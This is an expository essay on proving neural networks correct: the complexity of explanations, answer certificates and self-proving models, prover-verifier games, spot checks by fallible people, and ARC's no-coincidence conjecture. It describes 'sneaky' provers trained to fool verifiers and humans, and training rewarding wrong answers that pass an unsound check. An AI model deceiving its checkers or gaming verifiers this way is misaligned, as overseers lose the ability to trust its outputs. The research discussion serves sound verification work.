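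There is only one minimal set of features that determines the answer on every input. A feature belongs to it exactly when, on some input, changing that feature alone changes the answer. We can leave out all the other features at once, because we could change them one at a time and the answer would stay the same at every step. This also makes it easy to refute a false claim that 10 features are enough. We only need 11 features and, for each of them, one input on which changing it alone changes the answer.

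The answer to the easier question may be less useful, however. In the voting example, every vote matters on some input, so the set contains all 21 votes. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) makes the same criticism of explanations that must hold without exception, and studies a looser kind, in which the chosen features only have to make the answer predictable to a given degree. For one input, this degree is the probability that another input with the same values for the chosen features gets the same answer. For the wider question, it is the average of these probabilities over all the inputs considered.

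Averaging over inputs makes the search easier. Suppose a classifier has two features, a and b, and answers "no" only when a = 1 and b = 0. All four inputs are equally likely. The input a = 1, b = 1 gets "yes", and if we fix no features, a random input gets the same answer with probability 0.75. Fixing a = 1 lowers this to 0.5, because one of the two remaining inputs gets "no". So adding a feature to an explanation can make it worse for a single input. But the average of this probability over all four inputs rises from 0.625 to 0.75 when we fix a at each input's own value, and the 2026 paper proves that fixing another feature never lowers this average.

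A simple search therefore works. It starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one that matters least, stopping when any further removal would push the average below the target. Removing features never raises the average, so if no single feature can be removed, no group can be either. For one input, however, removing two features together might succeed where removing either one alone fails, just as v₂ and v₃ could be removed from the toy XOR circuit only as a pair.

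For any network and a fixed dataset, this search quickly finds a set from which nothing more can be removed. The same task for a single input is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. But the search uses an average over the dataset, so its result supports a claim about that sample and doesn't show that the explanation holds for every input the network could receive.

### From one model to every model

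The polynomial hierarchy can also be used to rank claims about many models. The ranking below is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem. It assumes that inputs have a fixed length, that explanations can't be much longer than the description of the network, and that testing one explanation on one input is quick.

| Claim | Form | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|
| This model is right on this input | No "for all" or "there is" | P |
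| This model is right on every input | For all inputs | First (coNP) |
| Every model of this design is right on every input | For all models and inputs | First (coNP) |
| This model has a short explanation that holds on every input | There is an explanation, for all inputs | Second (Σ₂ᵖ) |
| One short explanation holds for every model on every input | There is an explanation, for all models and inputs | Second (Σ₂ᵖ) |
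| Every model has a short explanation that holds on every input | For all models there is an explanation, for all inputs | Third (Π₃ᵖ) |

In the third row, the two "for all"s count as one, because a setting of the weights and an input can be treated as a single longer input, and one bad pair refutes the claim. This may be surprising because there are so many possible models. A network with only 432 weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2⁶⁹¹² possible settings, a number with 2,081 digits.

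That claim is almost always false, since a network whose weights are all 0 gives the same answer to everything. It makes more sense to ask about the networks a particular training recipe can produce. "Every seed leads to a network that is right on every input" is still in coNP, because a seed and an input are enough to refute it. To check the refutation, someone has to repeat the training with that seed and run the resulting network on that input. That counts as quick in complexity theory if the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the problem's size, but hardly anyone could afford it for a large language model.

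A claim about every model can also have a short proof. One example is Gross and colleagues' proof that their program never overstates the accuracy of any network of the given design.

The last two rows differ only in their order. If one explanation has to work for every model, we look for it once and then test it against all models and inputs. If each model may have its own explanation, the claim is easier to satisfy but can be harder to settle. To refute it, someone has to produce a model and show that every short explanation of it fails somewhere. (ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, the subject of a later section, also promises each network its own evidence.)

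The explanation must be short, because without a limit on length, a full copy of the network would count as an explanation of itself and the claim would be trivially true. The levels are upper limits, so a claim can be easier than its form suggests. For example, the claim about the smallest set of features for every input has the form "there is … for all", but the uniqueness argument brings it down to coNP.

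Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Certification with an NP Oracle*, discuss a problem with the same three-part form. The problem is to find the smallest number k such that, for every input, there is a set of k features which, when held fixed, keep the answer the same for all values of the other features. They note that a method at the third level solves the problem, but whether it is that hard is an open question.

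### When there is no limit on size

A computer with enough time could, in principle, solve all the problems so far by trying every case. This is not true of problems about programs that may run for any length of time. In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

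No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program sorts every list correctly. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then sorts its input list. The new program sorts every list if P eventually stops, and never sorts anything if P runs forever. We could therefore use the algorithm to decide whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

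An ordinary network with inputs of a fixed length always stops after the same number of steps, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Transformers, however, can read texts of different lengths. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformer encoders, which read a text and classify it. It shows that, for the idealised encoders theorists commonly study, no algorithm can always determine whether a given encoder accepts at least one text.

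Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable when numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do on real computers, but that some versions are *NEXPTIME-hard*. NEXPTIME resembles NP, except that the certificate and the time to check it may grow exponentially. Mathematicians have proved that no quick method solves NEXPTIME-hard problems, so this result doesn't depend on P differing from NP.

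Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but we can still prove something about one program, even for infinitely many inputs, as the Lean proofs for planning programs do.

The step from one case to all cases has a close parallel in logic. A *structure* is a collection of objects with relations between them, such as towns and the roads that connect them. A computer can check whether the sentence "every town has a road to another town" is true for a map of 50 towns by going through at most 2,500 pairs. The same approach works for any sentence about objects and their relations in any one finite structure, though it may be slow.

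Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether such a sentence is true in all finite structures. The proof again uses programs that may not stop. A finite structure can record a finished run of a program P, with objects for the steps and the memory cells. One can write a sentence that is true of a structure exactly when the structure is not such a record. This sentence is true in all finite structures if and only if P never stops.

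As with coNP, the difficulty is in confirming a claim rather than refuting it. If a sentence fails in some finite structure, a computer checking finite structures in order of size will eventually find the failure. But no procedure can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures.

Limiting a claim to finite structures can make it harder to confirm. Kurt Gödel showed that every sentence that is true in all structures, finite and infinite, has a proof, so a systematic search would eventually find it. "Every ordered collection with at least one object has a last object" has no such proof, because it is true for finite collections but false for the whole numbers.

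### Do trained networks escape the worst case?

The networks in hardness proofs encode logic puzzles, and nobody trains a network for that purpose, so hardness results may tell us little about the networks people actually use. The aircraft networks support this view, since Katz and colleagues could prove what they wanted to know about them even though they had up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off.

Allowing small errors can also make a hard problem easy. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives a method that works for any model and finds features that almost determine an answer. The explanation may be wrong for a small share of the inputs it covers, and the method may fail on a small share of the inputs that need explaining. The running time is at most polynomial in the number of features, the average size of an exact explanation, and one divided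 by each of these two shares, so the method is efficient when exact explanations need few features on average.

This guarantee holds for inputs in which each feature is randomly 0 or 1. If the features are pixels, such inputs look like static, and a method could work on nearly all of them and still fail on every photograph. According to the 2021 paper, several aspects of the approach extend to other kinds of input, but the main theorem doesn't cover those inputs.

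Restricting an explanation to realistic inputs can make it harder to find. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) give the example of a decision tree that tells pictures of the digit 0 from pictures of the digit 1. We can quickly find a set of pixels that guarantees the answer "0" and would stop doing so if any pixel were removed. But the guarantee has to hold even if the remaining pixels show part of a cat. To ignore such pictures, we first need a program that recognises realistic ones, which is a harder task than telling two digits apart and may require a neural network. The explanation then depends on that network too, and finding the explanation becomes NP-hard.

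Adolfi and colleagues answer the objection more directly. They accept that trained networks could have a helpful internal structure, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because circuit searches give unfaithful and inconsistent results. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, any quick method for finding the smallest sufficient circuit must fail in more than a small number of cases.

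Neither point is conclusive. Trained networks are a tiny share of all possible networks, so a method could fail on very many networks and still work on trained ones. The poor results of circuit searches could also have other causes, such as the choice of patching values or redundant routes through the network, which would remain even if the smallest circuit were easy to find.

The objection is weakest when somebody is looking for the bad cases. A guarantee that KataGo wins most of its games would have been true, but it would have helped little against the adversary trained to beat it. By contrast, someone who wants to know how a network usually behaves can accept a few exceptions, so hardness results for perfect explanations matter much less.

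Hardness results therefore don't show that proof is infeasible for any particular trained network, and a successful proof for one network is weak evidence that another will allow one. Researchers who rely on trained networks being easier than the worst case have to identify the structure that makes them easier and check that a given network has it. Wu and colleagues found one such structure, a symmetry, in networks that combine card shuffles, but it gave a good bound for only about half of the networks they trained.

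## What does a certificate attached to each answer prove?

It is hard in general to prove that a network is right on every input, but someone with a single question only needs that answer to be right. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both, is 53. It adds this equation as a certificate:

212 × 1 + 159 × (−1) = 53

Dividing 212 and 159 by 53 gives exactly 4 and 3, so 53 is a common divisor. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53. This argument doesn't involve the model, so the answer would be just as certain if the model had guessed it.

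The divisions and the equation catch different mistakes. The answer 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. The answer 1 passes both divisions, but its certificate would need whole numbers a and b with 212a + 159b = 1. No such numbers exist, because 212a + 159b is always a multiple of 53.

For this pair, the check saves no work. Euclid's method, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder, finds the answer in two divisions. For numbers up to 10,000, the method can take 18 divisions, but the check always takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

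### One proof of soundness for every model

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train *self-proving models*, which attach such evidence to their answers. The evidence can be one message or an *interactive proof*, in which a verifier asks a series of questions and a *prover*, here the model, replies. The verifier is a fast program that people write for one task. If F(x) is the right answer to input x, the verifier has to meet two conditions:

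- **Completeness:** some honest prover can get the verifier to accept F(x) with certainty, for every x.
- **Soundness:** for every prover, every x and every wrong answer y, the verifier accepts y with probability at most s.

The number s is the *soundness error*, which is 0 for the divisor check. Soundness must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code.

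A separate quantity, *verifiability*, describes the model. It is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer when the input comes from a given distribution. The two guarantees have very different scopes:

| | Soundness | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Whose property it is | The verifier's | One trained model's |
| Inputs | Every input | An average over one distribution |
| Models | Every model, including future ones | This model only |
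| How people establish it | One mathematical proof | Tests on sampled inputs |

Soundness therefore generalises to new inputs and new models without further work, unlike any mechanistic account described so far. But we can't infer from it how often a model will produce an acceptable certificate, or why the model succeeds when it does. A model trained on small numbers might fail to certify most answers about large ones, but any certificate that passes the divisor check would still prove the answer correct.

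Verifiability also limits how often the model can be wrong. If the verifier accepts a share β of the answers, at least β − s of all the answers are right, because wrong answers get through with probability at most s. (Proofs about a model's overall accuracy, such as those of Gross and colleagues, reach a similar conclusion from the weights.)

A standard way to check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B is to pick a random list r of 0s and 1s and test whether A(Br) = Cr. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so 20 independent tests reduce the soundness error s, the probability that a wrong answer passes, to about one in a million. When s is not 0, it is easily mistaken for the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, which can be very different. Suppose s is 1% and a model gives a right answer with a valid certificate only once in 1,000 tries. In 100,000 tries, the verifier accepts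 100 right answers and up to 999 wrong ones, so about 91% of the accepted answers could be wrong.

Retrying has a similar effect. Amit and colleagues suggest that a user could ask the model again when an answer fails the check. This is safe for the divisor check, but with s at 1%, the chance of accepting at least one of a hundred wrong answers is up to 63%. The user can reduce this risk by repeating the check on each answer, with fresh random choices each time, enough times to make s tiny.

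Interaction also lets people certify more claims. Complexity theorists proved around 1990 that every yes-or-no question a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, a result summarised in *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026). These questions include all of coNP, so if right answers are quick to check, even the claim that a network is right on every input of a given length has an interactive proof, although it may have no short certificate. However, the honest prover may need to do an exponential amount of work.

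### Training a model to certify its answers

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. *Transcript learning* starts with accepted certificates from an honest prover and trains the model to reproduce the answer and the certificate token by token. For common divisors, an extended version of Euclid's method supplies the certificates. For problems that are hard to solve, people can sometimes work backwards, for example by multiplying chosen primes to get a number whose factors they already know. The model may, however, learn the quirks of how people built the examples.

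In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own answers and certificates, and training makes the ones that the verifier accepts more likely. This method needs no honest prover, but the model learns nothing until some of its certificates pass, so Amit and colleagues first trained it with transcript learning. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of this method. If the check that determines the reward is unsound, training can reward wrong answers that pass it.

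Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning reaches an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε after N examples if

N ≥ 4 (C × B₁ × B₂ / ε)²

Here C is the largest number of tokens the prover sends, B₁ bounds how sharply the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and B₂ bounds the size of the weights. Halving the length of the certificates cuts the required number of examples to a quarter. The theorem is at best a rough guide, because it assumes a training problem with no misleading local peaks, and real networks don't meet that assumption.

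In the experiment, small transformers with 6.3 million weights learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The team tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

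A rejected certificate was poor evidence that the answer was wrong. With plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, but about 97% of the rejected answers were right. Even for the best model, roughly two thirds of the rejected answers were right.

The run with verifier feedback took a month and four days, starting from a model that certified fewer than half of its answers. The runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each, but they required someone to already know an efficient way to compute the certificates.

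The intermediate steps came from Euclid's method, cut off after a fixed number of steps. A model that had learned only to carry out those steps could not certify pairs that need more. The trained models certified more pairs than this limit allows, so they must have learned something else too, but we can't tell what from the certificates.

The team wrote the numbers in base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, because earlier work by Charton had found that transformers do best on numbers built from the prime factors of the base. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and in base 210 it also shows whether the number is divisible by 3 or 7. The models may therefore read some common factors directly from the digits. A certificate only confirms the pairs that the models get right, but an account of that mechanism might predict which pairs they get wrong.

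### When the verifier is also trained

People can write a verifier by hand only if they can state exactly what it should check. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train the verifier as well. They reward it for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and reward a more powerful prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. In one task, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learns to look there. If there is no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejects it.

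The order of play matters. A verifier that sees the problem before choosing its strategy can commit to the right answer and ignore the prover. If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send nothing informative, because the verifier would use any information to say "no" when "no" is right. It works best if the verifier commits first, before either side sees the problem. An outcome is then stable exactly when the protocol is complete and sound, provided the available verifiers include one that allows such a protocol. If both commit at the same time, a complete and sound protocol is still stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

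These theorems describe perfectly trained players. Real training falls short of that, so whether a trained verifier is sound, meaning that no possible prover can fool it, is an empirical question. Anil and colleagues tested this by freezing the verifier and optimising messages directly to fool it, and the protocol still worked. Verifiers trained with cooperative provers were easily deceived, so the adversarial training clearly helped. But, like a Go program's record against known attacks, this result doesn't establish soundness.

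Learned verifiers are attractive because they can handle larger problems. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) trains verifiers that can only query the model. It acknowledges that Gross and colleagues get stronger guarantees by using the model's weights, but says their approach does not yet scale to the problems the paper considers.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution is correct, "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect ones that fool it. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the verifier's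 resistance to deception did not carry over to them. That is acceptable if a reader knows that the text comes from the helpful prover, but a certificate is supposed to work without that knowledge.

Asking one model to be both correct and easy to check can also lower its accuracy, an effect known as the legibility tax. In the divisor experiment, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by training one model to solve the problem and a second to translate the solution into a form that a weaker verifier can check. Because the reader then gets a text written for checking, the certificate is even less reliable as a description of how the first model found its answer.

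### Spot checks and people who make mistakes

In a *doubly efficient* interactive proof, the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less time. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends such proofs to computations that consult an *oracle*, a source such as a human expert or the web that can answer questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. It uses a single prover, whereas earlier proposals relied on a debate between two models, which assumes that they are equally capable and that one of them is truthful.

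No single-prover method of this kind can cover every such computation. If changing any one of the oracle's answers could change the result, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore mainly study *robust* computations, in which the result stays the same as long as at most a share ε of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then rely on spot checks. Suppose a prover lists 10,000 expert judgements behind its result, and ε is 5%. If more than 5% of them are false, 100 random checks have less than a 0.6% chance of missing them all. If fewer are false, the result is right anyway. (When later questions depend on earlier answers, the verifier also needs to know that the prover has not changed its list along the way. The prover therefore sends checksums, short summaries of the list, at the start.)

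Robustness is a stronger assumption than it looks. In one of the paper's examples, every passage of a legal contract has to be correct. If one passage in 10,000 is bad, the right verdict is "no", but 100 random checks would miss it 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover would only need to falsify the majority answer for the one bad passage. To catch that reliably, the verifier would still need more expert judgements than there are passages.

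The verifier may also be a person who makes mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a language model and accepts its claim after enough passed checks. To calculate the risk of accepting a false claim, they need two limits for each check: how often it passes a false claim, and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. For a true claim, the chance of acceptance is at least

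the product, over all the checks, of (chance of an adequate reply) × (chance that the person checks it correctly)

so every further check gives a true claim another chance to fail.

One of their examples is a conference schedule that has to meet J requirements. Checking a random requirement exposes a bad schedule with probability at least 1/J. With 50 requirements and a single conflict, it takes 149 random checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%, about three times as many as checking each requirement once. If the person does 99% of the checks correctly and every mistake leads to rejection, a schedule without conflicts would pass all 149 checks only 22% of the time.

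The matrix test does much better, because a product with even one wrong entry fails at least half the time. Five tests cut the risk of accepting a wrong product to about 3%, before allowing for human error. Using assumed figures for mental effort, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five tests meet their error targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. Spot checks therefore work well when a task's structure makes a single error show up in many places, but contracts and schedules don't have that structure by default.

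These calculations are only as reliable as the two limits. Zhang and colleagues used a second language model as the verifier in their simulations and did not measure people's error rates. The answers this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

### Mathematics checked by a machine

A proof checker such as Lean is a hand-written verifier that can check an unusually wide range of claims. Amit and colleagues count systems that write proofs for such checkers as self-proving models. The proof is the certificate, and it is sent as a single message.

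In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many of them come with Lean proofs. TNW reported that, according to OpenAI, the results without formal proofs could contain errors. If Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician can rely on the formal theorem without trusting the model or following the argument. Without such a proof, someone has to follow the argument, and even a careful referee can miss a mistake. A result without a formal proof may still be true, just as most of the rejected answers in the divisor experiment were right.

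Lean certifies the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem people had in mind. Zhang and colleagues mention this problem when discussing a 2023 system that turned informal proofs into formal ones. For example, someone might express "y is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159" as "y divides 212 and 159", omitting "greatest". Lean would then accept a proof for y = 1. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they make every conclusion provable. For instance, any claim about all even primes greater than 2 can be proved, because there are no such numbers.

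A formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so comparing it with the intended theorem takes less work than refereeing the proof. But the reader has to know the subject and check the definitions the statement uses. The same applies to the constraints in the planning theorems described earlier.

### Tasks without a checkable rule

A verifier needs a rule for which answers are right. The definitions of Amit and colleagues can allow several right answers, or answers that are close enough, but somebody still has to specify what counts. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, classifies tasks by how far the input X determines the desired output Y, using the ratio

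R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the input removes. Arithmetic is "fully verifiable", with R* = 1. Medical diagnosis is "ideally verifiable", because the input may lack information that further tests could supply. Creative writing is "unverifiable", because the best output depends partly on taste. A certificate could confirm that a poem has 14 lines, but it could not settle whether the poem is good.

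Majumdar's classification shows whether a task has a determinate answer, but such an answer can still be hard to check. For example, the question of whether a tour can visit every town exactly once counts as fully verifiable, although a "no" may have no short certificate.

Hasan (2026) claims in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that there is a limit even for tasks with a precise rule. Hasan measures how complicated a string x is by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the size of the smallest program that can print x. It is high for a million random digits, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can output them. In Hasan's setting, x records an AI system's input, its output and a policy, and P(x) means that the output obeys the policy. Hasan assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed share of all strings of that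 length satisfy P. Some compliant records must then be very complex, because there are too few short programs to produce them all.

Hasan's theorem is about a formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For every large enough n, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose a fixed proof system could prove, for any large n, that some particular string x has no program shorter than n. A short program could then search through all the proofs until it found one of such a statement, and output the x it mentions. This program needs only a fixed amount of text plus the number n, which takes about log n digits to write down. For large n, that is far shorter than n, so x would have a short program and the proven statement would be false. Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above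 a given complexity.

The theorem is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem is essentially a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, with P(x) added. The system cannot prove that x is complex, but certifying that x obeys the policy doesn't require that proof. Suppose the policy is that the output must be an even number. About half of possible outputs comply, so Hasan's assumption holds. Some of the compliant outputs contain a million random digits, but the last digit is still enough to prove that they comply. The divisor check also works for numbers of any complexity.

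Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each record instead of relying on a universal verifier. But if the conclusion were right, some compliant records would have no such proof in the system.

Some policies have compliant cases that a given formal system cannot certify. If a program that always finishes can decide whether a record complies, any formal system strong enough to follow that program can prove every compliant case. No such program exists for a policy such as "the program in this output never stops". If a sound formal system could prove every compliant case of that policy, a computer could determine whether any given program stops by running it while searching for a proof that it never does. Turing proved that this is impossible.

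## Does every success have an explanation that can be checked?

Some true claims have no proof in a given formal system, but people can have good reasons to believe a claim without a proof. For instance, mathematicians are confident that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π, though nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains such confidence with a *no-coincidence principle*, which says that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. It would be an outrageous coincidence if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π. Nobody has seen any sign of a reason for this, so it is probably false.

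The reason can be an informal argument rather than a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, which are in a certain sense more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Up to 100, there are 13 of the first kind and 11 of the second. Mathematicians have an informal explanation for this pattern, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

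ARC wants to apply the principle to neural networks. A trained network predicts text far better than one with random weights, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing in its structure were responsible. So there should be an explanation, though perhaps not one that a person could understand. ARC stated this belief as a precise conjecture so that people could debate whether it is true.

### The conjecture

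The conjecture is about logic circuits, which are fixed arrangements of gates such as AND and NOT, and not parts of a neural network as in earlier sections. A circuit is *reversible* if each of its gates always turns different inputs into different outputs. For a reversible circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and a string of advice a, such that:

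- for every C with property P(C), some a of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such a exists.

A random circuit should almost never have this property. Suppose it behaves like a random reshuffling of all strings of 3n bits, which is unproved but widely conjectured for deep enough circuits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything. For each of them, the output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that this never happens is roughly

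(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, there are about a million inputs, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. We therefore expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

This is so unlikely that luck should not produce even one circuit with the property once n is large. ARC suggests, as an example, random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. For n = 20, there are at most about 2²³¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to build a circuit of this kind, but the chance that a random reshuffling has the property is about 1 in 2¹⁵¹³⁰⁰⁰.

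Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit, for example, turns final zeros into final ones. ARC hopes that every other circuit with the property has a reason too, and that someone could write it down briefly enough for V to check. The conjecture itself states only that some advice works, whether or not the advice describes a reason.

The verifier V's acceptance of a circuit is weaker than a proof that the circuit has the property. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ different input endings now matter, so the chance of having the property rises to about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept all of these circuits that have the property, but it may be unable to distinguish them from the rest, so it will probably accept many that don't have it. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are a tiny share of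 all circuits.

ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. It dropped this partly because a verifier could test for it without any advice, by running the circuit on a few inputs. That test doesn't work for P(C). With n = 100, a typical circuit lacks the property, but a random input ending in 100 zeros has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of showing this.

### How it weakens NP = coNP

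To see how hard it is to decide P(C), take any ordinary circuit D that turns n bits into one bit. From it, build a reversible circuit C that divides its 3n input bits into three blocks of n bits, x, y and z:

- if D(x) = 1, C leaves all three blocks unchanged;
- if D(x) = 0, C flips every bit of z and leaves x and y unchanged.

Since x never changes, running C twice restores the input, so C is reversible. An input ends in n zeros when z is all zeros. If D(x) = 1 for some x, C leaves these zeros unchanged for that x, so the output also ends in n zeros and P(C) is false. If D(x) = 0 for every x, C always turns the zeros into ones, so P(C) is true. Therefore P(C) holds exactly when D is *unsatisfiable*, meaning no input makes it output 1.

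ARC's footnote gives the same construction but concludes that P(C) holds when D is satisfiable. It should say "unsatisfiable", which is the version that supports ARC's claim. Deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, so deciding P(C) is at least as hard.

If V never accepted a circuit without the property, whatever the advice, the advice would be a short certificate for a coNP-complete problem, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, such a verifier exists. The conjecture is therefore a much weaker version of NP = coNP, in which V may be wrong about a small share of circuits.

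ARC agrees with most theorists that NP and coNP differ, so its belief in the conjecture depends on the gap between 99% and 100%. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC explains that nearly all random objects look random, but not all do. A random string of ten million bits, for example, almost certainly has between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, but a few strings fall outside that range. V only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a way that could give it the property, while a perfect verifier would also have to determine whether each unusual circuit has it.

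*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* examines how much the 99% figure matters. It translates a circuit into another that has the property if the original does, and lacks it if V wrongly accepted the original. A circuit then passes only if V accepts both versions. If each translation catches at least half of the remaining mistakes, 14 rounds reduce the share of wrongly accepted circuits from 1% to less than one in a million. This halving is an extra assumption, and the computation needed for checking could grow very fast with the number of rounds. The post's author leans towards thinking that the conjecture is false, but notes that a disproof would also prove that P differs from NP, which makes one unlikely soon.

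There is little evidence that every success has an explanation that can be checked. ARC reports that when it generated small reversible circuits with the property, the reason was obvious from looking at them, but it accepts that this doesn't settle the question for large circuits. It also proved a similar principle for triangles in random networks of points and lines. With three groups of 10,000 points and a 1% chance of a line between any two points in different groups, we expect about a million triangles. When a large enough network has far more triangles than expected, there is always short advice that explains the excess and that a verifier can check in time proportional to the number of lines. ARC thinks this setting is too simple for the result to be much evidence about circuits.

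### The case against

DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, argues that it would be strange if true statements usually had good reasons. If NP and coNP differ, the number of true logical statements of length n without a reasonably short proof grows exponentially with n. Either mathematicians mostly happen to meet statements that do have reasonably short proofs, or some truths have good reasons that don't lead to short proofs.

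ARC takes the second option and looks for *heuristic arguments*, such as the estimate for random circuits above and the error estimates it prefers to compact proofs. Such an argument can be convincing without being a proof, and a later discovery can overturn it. DeDeo objects that mathematicians use the principle to choose what to prove next, so a belief they can't prove is of little use to them. This is less of a problem for ARC, because a good estimate of how often a network fails is useful even without a proof.

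DeDeo also offers a possible counterexample. A standard formula for the number of primes below n slightly overestimates it for every n that anyone has checked, but Littlewood proved in 1914 that the true count eventually overtakes the formula. DeDeo regards the enormous size of the first crossing point as an unexplained coincidence, and gives e^(e^(e^79)) as the best upper limit on it. That limit dates from 1933, and mathematicians have since lowered it to about 10³¹⁶. The example is weak because they also have an informal explanation of why the formula usually overestimates.

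A commenter on the conjecture objects more generally that most mathematical truths are arbitrary. For example, a simple program may run for 15,000 steps without stopping, and there may be no shorter explanation than running it. ARC replies that this is only a problem if the result is surprising given how many programs one could have picked. It takes 10 bits to single out one of 1,024 programs. If each has a 1% chance of doing something odd, about ten will, and none of the ten needs an explanation. The principle applies only when a coincidence is too unlikely for the number of candidates to explain it, and ARC chose P(C) to meet that condition.

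It is less clear that a network's success meets this condition. Training searches through an enormous number of possible networks and can find something very unlikely by luck. A reason for the success therefore has to be judged against how much searching produced the network. This complication doesn't arise for P(C), because there are too few circuits for any of them to be likely to satisfy it by luck.

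### From circuits to neural networks

Another commenter proposed a version of the conjecture for transformers. For a process that generates text with some regularity, P(T) is the property that transformer T predicts this text well on average. There should then be a polynomial-time verifier that accepts every transformer with this property when given suitable short advice, but rejects 99% of all transformers whatever advice it gets.

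This version may be true for an uninteresting reason. A few test texts can't refute a claim about an average, as the commenter points out, but a longer list can separate the good transformers from the rest if most transformers predict the text much worse than the good ones do. For each size of transformer, there is a list of polynomial length that works for every transformer of that size, and theorists widely expect that a computer can generate such lists efficiently. If the process is also quick to run, the verifier doesn't need an explanation. ARC's first version for circuits had the same weakness.

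The original conjecture is therefore more relevant to rare failures than to average success. Sampling can confirm that a network is right 95% of the time, but it can't rule out a failure that happens once in 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. Even for rare failures, nobody has shown that the conjecture about circuits implies anything about trained networks.

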